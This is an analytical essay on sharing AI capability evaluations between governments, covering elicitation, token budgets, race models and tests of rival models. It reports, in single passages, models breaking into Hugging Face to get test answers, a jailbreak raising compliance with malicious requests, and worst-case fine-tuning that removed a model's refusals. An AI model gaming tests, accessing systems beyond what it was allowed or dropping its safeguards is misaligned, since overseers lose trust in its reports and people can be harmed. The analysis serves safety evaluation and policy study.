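Elicitation usually doesn't change a model's weights. But if a country has a good model and uses it poorly, a partner's methods could help it get the model's full performance without any new training.

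### Why a test for danger looks for the ceiling

A business choosing a model wants to know how well it usually works, but a government worried about cyber attacks wants to know the most a determined attacker could get out of it. Such an attacker will rewrite prompts that fail, connect better tools and pay for more computing. If testers give up sooner than the attacker would, they may judge a dangerous model to be safe.

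So testers do the same, and sometimes train the model further. They also let it try again, which can matter a great deal. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Repeated attempts help a hacker more than someone in a laboratory, because the hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, while each failed laboratory attempt may take days and use up materials.

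### Five words that raised scores

Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 18 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 5. How many bags does the baker need? A model that answers immediately has to reach 6 in a single step. If it first writes 4 × 12 = 48 and then 48 − 18 = 30, it can read each result back and use it in the next step. Writing out the steps also gives the model more computation, because it does a limited amount for each piece of text it produces.

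Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got models to do this by adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer. Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described a program that searched for better wording. It found a longer sentence that also told the model "to be sure we have the right answer". These were the scores of an OpenAI model of the time on two sets of mathematical word problems:

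| Words added | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| The longer sentence | 82.0% | 43.0% |

Even "Let's think" on its own brought the MultiArith score to 57.5%, without any change to the model's weights. Kojima and colleagues saw similar gains with PaLM, a large Google model. A five-word phrase like "Let's think step by step" is very easy to pass to a rival.

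The advantage wouldn't have lasted, though, because Kojima and colleagues published the phrase and everyone could use it at once. Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have the instruction in their system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to work through intermediate steps without being asked. A tester who gave the phrase to a rival today would therefore give the rival almost no advantage.

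### What testers can add today

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measured how far changes made after pre-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent. It wanted to know how large a safety margin to add to test results, since later improvements might unlock dangerous abilities that testers had missed. OpenAI's own post-training had raised the agent's performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to a summary on the research site PulseAugur. METR then adjusted the prompts and tools itself, but the further gains were small and not statistically significant.

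On that evidence, outside testers had little to leak, because the valuable know-how was in OpenAI's training, which METR didn't control. But GPT-4 was also bad at long tasks, so there was a limit to how much it could gain from more time or better tools.

Newer models make much better use of extra computing, which testers measure in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from Britain's AISI, reported that recent models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allow. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

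Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Another doubling, to 100 million tokens, would bring the model to about 35%.

The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be advancing. AISI estimates how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. *More compute, more capability* puts this at roughly 2 hours for the leading models with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in this measure was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Two governments that tested the same models with different budgets could therefore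 disagree about how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

The methods behind these gains are not secret. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by AISI staff and others, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) deliberately used simple ones. They gave models large budgets, replaced the early part of long sessions with a summary so that the models didn't run out of room, and let them submit up to 999 answers per task. In half of the main runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. Because better methods may exist, they treat their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

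A rival laboratory can copy all of this from the published paper. It would still have to pay for computing, but a single test doesn't cost much. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its cyber suite would cost about $3,550. Using a model this way for thousands of real tasks would cost far more, but a joint test wouldn't help a rival pay for that.

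Extra computing doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The gains were largest where a model could check its own work, for example by running a program. An institute with a good way of eliciting abilities that are hard to check, such as those in biology, might therefore have more to protect than one that only gives its models more tokens.

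### Training a model to be dangerous

The most thorough elicitation changes the model's weights. In August 2025 OpenAI was about to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, which anyone could then train further. Testing only the released version would have understated what an attacker could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

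The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it further, giving it a web browser for biology and a coding environment for hacking challenges. Some of the training material came from published tests.

The trained model was still generally weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for these dangers. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the trained versions hadn't reached "High" in either field. OpenAI decided to release the model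 partly because of these findings.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. Their comparison therefore probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss would add.

This was training in the ordinary sense, since it changed the weights. But it did not change the model that OpenAI published, and it did not advance the frontier, because o3 could already do better. It was also meant to inform a decision about release. Calling it assessment is reasonable as long as the developer keeps the trained version and the detailed know-how to itself.

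In a joint version of the exercise, the partner could come away with a more dangerous model, or at least with experience of making one, which is much closer to what it would gain from joint development. OpenAI kept its trained versions to itself and published only an outline of the procedure. Two governments could do something similar if the developer trained the model alone and shared its score with the other side.

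### The dispute over OpenDevin

Testers need software to run a model as an agent, and good software of this kind can be a product in its own right.

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to build benchmarks that would show how close AI agents were to doing consequential real-world work. It eventually awarded $25 million, including $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a project led by Graham Neubig to build a benchmark of web-based office tasks. Neubig also co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source coding agent called OpenDevin.

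defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned the grant because Neubig was working to make agents more capable. The post raised the same concern about a grant of $1,045,620 to Princeton University, where Karthik Narasimhan was to lead work on a software engineering benchmark. Narasimhan's public profile gave building intelligent agents as a goal.

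Open Philanthropy had addressed this objection before defun raised it. Its *Request for proposals* excluded projects whose main aim was a better agent, but accepted that some projects might incidentally improve agents while establishing a baseline score. At a webinar for applicants, Max Nadeau said that benchmark builders often put some effort into a capable agent to show accurately what existing models can do, but expected most of the effort to go into measurement. The webinar's slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, added that keeping a benchmark private could reduce the risk in some cases.

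The foundation also admitted that the benchmarks might speed up AI. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, asked 47 people who worked on catastrophic risks from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. One respondent said that paying for a $5 million training run for agents seemed bad, but that smaller adjustments costing under $1 million were probably worthwhile.

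The survey is weak evidence that the grants were harmless. Cotra led the funding programme, chose the people to ask and knew who had answered, and some of the people she asked may have hoped for money from the same foundation. But the survey shows that the foundation had considered the risk.

The grant produced a benchmark of office work, *TheAgentCompany* (2024), in which Neubig and colleagues acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support. They tested models inside OpenHands, formerly called OpenDevin, so the benchmark and the agent were closely connected. There is no public account of how much of the money, if any, went into improving the agent. Rivals could have used any improvement, because the agent's code was public.

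An AI safety institute faces the same choice. It can test models with an ordinary agent and risk underestimating them, or it can build a better agent and then have to decide who may use it.

### When a measure guides the builder

A precise test can help a developer even if it comes with no advice on prompts or tools. Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at some dangerous task and is comparing two training methods. Over a very large number of tasks, one would produce a model that succeeds 20% of the time and the other a model that succeeds 25% of the time. With n tasks for each model, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much chance affects it, is:

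√((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / n)

With 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two methods' scores is 8.3 percentage points, so luck could easily hide a five-point difference. With 1,000 tasks it falls to 1.9 points, and the developer can usually tell which method is better. A regulator needs the same precision to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so it is hard to make a test less useful to the developer without also making it less useful to the regulator.

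Wallace and colleagues used test results to guide training. They used a public hacking benchmark to decide when to stop training. In early biology tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they created extra training material for that skill. The model still fell short of the experts, so identifying the weakness was not enough to close the gap.

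As with FrontierMath, a developer gets this guidance only if it can run the test on each new version, so it matters whether partners share the test itself or only its results.

### What it costs to share less

Partners can exchange results without sharing their methods, but a result is hard to interpret without its method, as AISI's estimates of 2 hours and 14 hours for the same generation of models show. The partner receiving a result needs to know at least the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and even then it can't check for mistakes. In the 2024 network pilot, the three teams found out why their scores differed only after sharing their code and logs.

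Partners could also test only non-sensitive abilities, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest may avoid the risk that elicitation techniques help a rival. This would protect secrets about weapons or power grids, but it may not stop the techniques from being used elsewhere. Kojima and colleagues tried their phrase on school arithmetic, and it also helped with many other tasks. The simple methods that McFadyen and colleagues used improved results in both mathematics and cybersecurity. Partners who avoid sensitive subjects also learn little about the dangers that gave them a reason to cooperate.

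A secure test environment could hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. One possible procedure would work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a test program and on what it may report.
2. The developer sends an encrypted copy of the model, and the tester sends encrypted questions, to an isolated computer.
3. The computer's hardware proves to both sides that it is running the agreed program.
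4. The program decrypts the model and the questions, runs the test, reports the score and deletes everything else.

Secrecy would make the test worse at finding the most the model can do. Good testers read a failed attempt, work out what went wrong and change the set-up, but here nobody could read the attempts. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a model can appear to have reached its limit when it has only run out of time or allowed steps. The testers could practise on another model first, though that wouldn't reveal every problem with the real one.

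Both sides would also have to trust the hardware, which might be difficult for China if an American company had made it. The computer would need to be powerful enough to run a leading model for tens of millions of tokens per task. An agent test would be even harder to seal off than a list of questions, because the agent needs tools and a realistic network.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

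A partner can sometimes act on a finding without knowing the method behind it. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The British agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to say which algorithms it affected.

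Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

People who run computer systems can protect themselves without knowing the attack by moving to the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should move by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines weren't optional.

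Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Publishing the details let other cryptographers check the work and put nobody at immediate risk, because neither attack affected any system in use.

In December outsiders had to trust what the governments and companies said. The secrecy also caused confusion. Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards two days before the American warning, and at first it was unclear whether the warning referred to that research. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

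How much the United States told Britain is not public. The United States may have shared the method as well as the finding through classified channels, and the British agency may or may not have checked the mathematics itself. The two governments gave everyone else, including China, only the finding.

Even that could help a rival, because a Chinese laboratory now knows that some cryptography in current use has a mathematical weakness and that two companies independently found such weaknesses with AI. The laboratory has good reason to spend computing power on a search, although it would still have to work out which algorithms to attack and how.

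## Does publishing what models can do draw in money and intensify the race?

Even a finding that includes no method can show a rival that a search is worth funding, as the cryptography warning did. Published test results may affect investors and governments similarly. If a score leads them to believe that AI is closer to doing valuable work than they had thought, they may spend more on it, and more capable models may arrive sooner. But the same score may lead them to spend more on safety or to support restrictions.

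### A day now for half a day later

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued that evaluators should publish more of their tasks, results and knowledge of AI agents' strengths and weaknesses, even though this might speed up AI development. At the time he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. He reasoned that a developer that underestimates its own model will probably take too few precautions, and that governments respond mostly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, so they need to see it.

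Christiano accepted that publishing what models can do could attract investors who had underestimated AI and show researchers what to fix. But he thought part of the speed-up would be temporary. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on the software that turns a model into an agent. If that software work was easy and valuable, someone would eventually do it, and capabilities would jump. Doing some of it early would leave fewer easy improvements for later.

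His guess was that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day. He also guessed that a later day was worth about twice as much as a present one for safety research, because researchers could study the dangers in more powerful systems directly. If g is the number of days given back, v is the value of a later day, and a present day is worth 1, then:

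net value = g × v − 1

With g = 0.5 and v = 2, the result is zero. Dangerous AI arrives half a day sooner, but the lost time is replaced in part by more useful time. Other guesses give very different results:

| Days given back (g) | Later day worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano was sympathetic to any value of g from 0 to 0.9, and thought a later day could be worth much more than 2 for policy. Nobody has measured either number. He also pointed out that g can be positive only for neglected kinds of work, because speeding up all kinds of AI progress by a day brings dangerous AI a day closer. By that reasoning, g should be lower for agents today, since companies no longer neglect them.

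Critics objected that using up easy improvements is hard to distinguish from discovering new capabilities. They also warned that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration this way, the accelerations would add up. Christiano thought faster progress was probably harmful overall by 2023, but less harmful than it looked.

He supported publishing mainly because he thought its benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration, a ratio he called a wild guess. He also thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. If it cut the risk by 20%, his ratio would imply that the harm from acceleration was 2 to 4%. Publishing would do more harm than good only if he had overestimated the ratio at least fivefold.

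### How the premises have held up

One of Christiano's premises has held up poorly. He expected agents to work in steps that people could follow, and thought they might reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that companies would probably train agents with reinforcement learning on whole complicated tasks, which would make them harder to check. Habryka's prediction was more accurate, since companies now buy training environments in bulk, and in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

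Christiano was right that models would gain more and more from reasoning in steps and using tools. He was also right that money would come even if evaluators didn't publish their results. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build agents, and a few evaluators were very unlikely to have stopped them by keeping results private.

He also argued that the people pushing AI forward fastest would learn least from public results, because they already knew the models well. That is plausible for their own models but less so for their rivals'. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A published result could probably redirect a leading laboratory's work in the same way.

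There is some sign that governments respond to evidence of capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The American executive order on early government access to models followed in June. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the announcement led to the order.

The half-day of later slowdown is the hardest premise to check. In May 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was still doubling every few months, so no slowdown is obvious. But nobody knows how fast progress would have been if evaluators had published less in 2023.

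### What thirty safety specialists thought

Ajeya Cotra faced the same question when Open Philanthropy was about to fund new benchmarks for AI agents. She told the people she surveyed that she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought it would still do more good than harm by convincing people that such AI might come soon, if that was true, and by making it possible to tie precautions to measured capabilities.

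Of the 47 people she asked, 30 replied and 25 favoured the funding, though 14 of those only leaned that way and 11 were positive. The 25 would still have been a majority if all 17 who didn't reply had been against it. The respondents' first instincts were less favourable. Only 16 of the 30 liked the idea at once, and 11 felt torn.

Cotra chose fairly senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years and who she thought would have their own opinions. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many people could each take a risky step alone. The most optimistic of them will probably take it, even if most of the others think it unwise.

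The survey was a reasonable check against that mistake, but it is much weaker evidence on whether benchmarks attract investment, because Cotra wasn't trying to sample investors or AI researchers who doubt the danger. The survey is also not fully independent of Christiano's argument. He was a respondent, and he and Cotra are married, which is why she barred his organisation's evaluation team from applying for the money.

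Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the four respondents who had no idea whether the funding would do more good than harm. He worried that tests would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous capabilities. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on AI. Habryka, who leaned positive, objected instead to paying for a $5 million training run. Soares's objection is more serious for Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10, because knowing about a danger helps only if somebody acts on it.

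### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Governments can also use test results to find out how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

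Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader won't choose full safety, because a safety level of 1 would give it a score of only 0.5, and the other team could beat that with a safety level just below 0.7. So the leader cuts its safety, the other team cuts further, and this continues until the leader's safety level is 0.3. The leader then scores 1.2, which the other team can't beat even with no precautions, so the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

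If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level in this example is half that capability. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because cutting corners would gain them nothing on average.

Knowing the other team's strength helps when the gap is wide. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.5, a leading team that knows both numbers can be completely safe and still win. If it knows only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 and run an unnecessary 10% risk.

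The formulas in the paper give the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that two teams might have:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, where skill matters less relative to cutting corners and the teams are less hostile, the teams are safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own. Two countries that start exchanging test results would move roughly from the middle row to the bottom one. That would raise the risk from 33% to 42% in the left-hand column and lower it from 78% to 67% in the right-hand column.

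### Luck, and how close the race is

The higher score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker side a chance. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, the probability that state 1 wins is:

P = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. Neglecting safety is more tempting when m is high, because a slightly better score then almost settles the race, whereas luck matters so much at low m that a state gains little by cutting corners.

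States then cut safety to win if they discover they are close in capability, and compete less if they discover they are far apart. Overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive (when m is high). In the example they plot, in which enmity is also high, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two at about m = 6. Nobody knows the value of m for AI, though they suggest it is higher when researchers can see clearly how extra resources lead to success.

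They illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but gave no proof. American intelligence overestimated the Soviet lead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A trustworthy count might have prevented some of that build-up. But openness also provoked competition. When the Soviet Union demonstrated its progress in space by launching Sputnik, the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

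The cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik in October 1957, on a rocket developed as a long-range missile, so it is hard to tell how much of the missile build-up was a response to secrecy and how much was a response to this very public success.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that know they are far behind to develop more safely, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests the opposite. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing firms, looks instead at information about whether rivals have stopped. When the danger is high compared with profits, each firm in the model wants to stop if, and only if, its rivals stop. If firms can't see this clearly, each tries to outlast the others. So knowing a rival's capability might speed up a race, while knowing that the rival has stopped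 could help to end it.

### Warnings that also reach competitors

In both capability-race models, everyone already knows how dangerous the technology is. A real evaluation can reveal a danger as well as a laboratory's lead over its rivals, and Ding models what happens when a laboratory's warning reveals both.

In the model, a laboratory has proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. The competitor knows this and treats each warning as weaker evidence that the laboratory is ahead than it otherwise would.

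Ding works through an example with invented numbers. Offering laboratories a reward for public warnings, such as a subsidy or good publicity, produces more warnings but also more racing. A confidential channel to defenders, added alongside public warnings, works much better:

| | Smaller reward | Larger reward | Smaller reward plus confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
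| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

The exact figures depend on the chosen inputs, and the model assumes that confidential reports never leak. It also leaves out public understanding, the benefit Christiano cared about most, which confidential reports do not improve. Still, it suggests that allied institutes could pass urgent findings to defenders confidentially and provoke less competition than an announcement would. The United States told Britain about the cryptographic weaknesses this way, through classified channels, although the public warning came soon afterwards.

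Evaluators can also publish results without ranking companies. In 2023 a reader of Christiano's argument suggested publishing only the best score on each task, without naming the model. The public would still learn what AI could do, but no company could advertise that its model had scored highest. Christiano's colleagues replied that their first report had a similar effect, because it showed how many agents completed each task.

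Anthropic's Mythos announcement shows how hard it is to trace a competitor's reaction. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme that gives trusted users access to models for cybersecurity. But that programme had existed since February, and Anthropic had published benchmark results along with its warning. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

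### Governments that test their rivals' models

A government can test a rival's model without any cooperation if the developer has published the weights. The United States has done this repeatedly with Chinese models and has used the results to promote American models.

In September 2025 CAISI, the American institute, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security findings were useful to anyone choosing a model, but Lutnick, whose department oversees the institute, seemed to be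 using the report to promote American AI.

Later reports were more measured. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, and reported that it was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

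To estimate the gap, the institute gave each model a single ability rating and each task a difficulty rating, then fitted these ratings to the results. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, and this 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

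The results behind that single rating differ widely between tests. On one mathematics competition, both models scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test that the institute built, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. The institute chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes deliberate selection less likely, but DeepSeek can't inspect PortBench. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier.

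So the same model could be two or eight months behind. Other measures vary as much. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the two countries at a record-low 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily celebrated a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Seven weeks later, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months. A percentage on a benchmark doesn't translate directly into months, so these figures may not conflict.

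In the race models, how close two states think they are can determine how many risks they take. Each government has its own reasons to favour a particular estimate of the gap, so a shared measurement could be valuable. But a shared measurement confirming that the race is very close could be the most dangerous result. According to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chinese advances had already increased the pressure on American companies by July and left Washington facing a decision about the direction of its AI policy.

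In July 2026, the United States and Britain also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. NIST reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyber attacks in the tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. Security teams could use this result to prepare, and politicians could use it to argue either that China is behind or that it is catching up.

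Some Americans want to make such tests a regular instrument of competition. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, and that the United States act with its allies against the global spread of Chinese models. The Chinese publication Wenhua Zongheng translated the report. Its introduction to the translation, reprinted in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking that would ultimately serve to suppress China. Chinese officials who see American tests that way have little reason to hand over an unreleased model for a joint test.

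### What investors did with Kimi K3's scores

The launch of Kimi K3 also provides some evidence of how investors react to a new model. Kimi K3 took first place on a public leaderboard for web programming, ahead of Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot said it cost about 40% less than comparable American models. Technology shares fell around the world. 卜, in *Kimi K3再掀“DeepSeek时刻*, quotes a JPMorgan analyst who attributed the fall to fears of a "DeepSeek 2.0" moment. An index of chip companies lost about 10% that week, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026).

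In this case, investors feared that cheaper models would reduce demand for expensive chips. Had that fear lasted, companies might have found it harder to raise money for data centres, which could have slowed progress at the frontier. That would be the opposite of the simple worry about publication, which is that an impressive score draws more money into AI.

The earlier DeepSeek shock didn't last, however. American technology shares fell in January 2025 after DeepSeek released a new model, then recovered once OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions of dollars. Fear of a rival may have encouraged some of that spending, though the companies already planned to spend heavily.

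In 2026, investors were again reacting to more than test scores, including the model's price and Moonshot's promise to publish its weights. The same week brought higher oil prices and a forecast of up to $64 billion in capital spending by the chip manufacturer TSMC. The scores came from private leaderboards, not governments. Investors evidently pay attention to evaluation results, but there is little sign so far that joint government tests lead them to move much money.

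### Trusted tests and paying customers

Government tests could also bring in money more slowly, through customers. A hospital or bank that can't judge a model for itself may buy one after an independent institute has tested it. The developer can then spend some of the extra revenue on research and computing power, which may advance the frontier.

Governments openly want published evaluations to draw in money. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), trust in AI and its adoption both depend on a shared understanding of why AI systems behave as they do, and outside evaluators have a crucial role in "promoting trusted adoption of AI". When the international network took its new name in 2025, Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* linked public trust to innovation, jobs and business opportunities.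 The American institute goes further in Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which presents better measurement as a help to the companies that develop AI as well as to those that adopt it.

No published study seems to have measured the effect on research spending, but an invented example gives an idea of its possible size. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, and a respected international test increases its sales by 2%, or $400 million. It spends half of that on research and computing, on top of the $40 billion it spends already. Its budget rises by 0.5%. If the budget was going to double every year anyway, the extra money brings any given level of spending forward by:

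365 × log₂(1.005) ≈ 2.6 days

The effect would be larger if the test opened a market that had been closed to AI, such as a cautious health service. It would be smaller if customers switched from one developer to another, since the industry's total revenue would not grow. A test that exposed serious faults could also reduce sales.

Customers sometimes adopt a model without waiting for a good report, though. By the time the American institute published its criticism of DeepSeek in 2025, downloads of the company's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The delivery company DoorDash saves money by using Anthropic's models only for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones. For such buyers, price may matter more than a government's evaluation.

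Adoption could also change the balance between countries. The network's members include the United States but not China, so any advantage from its methods will probably go first to companies that sell to members' governments and regulated industries. If China joined and its models did well in the same tests, Chinese developers could use the results to win customers who now distrust them. That prospect would give the Chinese government a commercial reason to cooperate, but the added competition for American companies would give the US government a reason to hesitate.

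## When have test results slowed or stopped a model?

A good test score can help a company sell a model. An alarming one can lead the company to hold the model back, but only if the test measures the danger correctly, people have agreed on a capability threshold beforehand, and a person or body with the authority to stop the work does so. Rivals close behind also have to stop at the same point, or they will soon build the same thing.

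In the invented example, the best models of countries A and B score 100 and 80. Suppose both scores rise by 2 points a month. The countries agree that a model scoring 110 could run dangerous cyber attacks on its own, and that they will stop improving their models at that score until they have better safeguards. A reaches 110 after 5 months and B after 15.

| What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|
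| Nothing | The frontier stays at 110 until the safeguards are ready |
| An accurate test: scores come out 6 points too low | A's model shows 110 when it is really at 116, so A halts three months late |
| An agreed threshold | A's developers argue about what 110 means while they train the next model |
| Authority: the testers can only write a report | A's developer decides for itself, and may carry on |
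| A rival that also stops | The frontier stays at 110 for ten months, then B passes it |

If country A stops alone, it holds back the frontier for as long as its lead lasts, which here is ten months. If its lead were two weeks, the delay would be two weeks. Even if both countries respect the limit, A loses its lead, because B keeps advancing until it also reaches 110.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

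*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds in their safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. None of them is Chinese. G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates, and the rest are American or American-owned.

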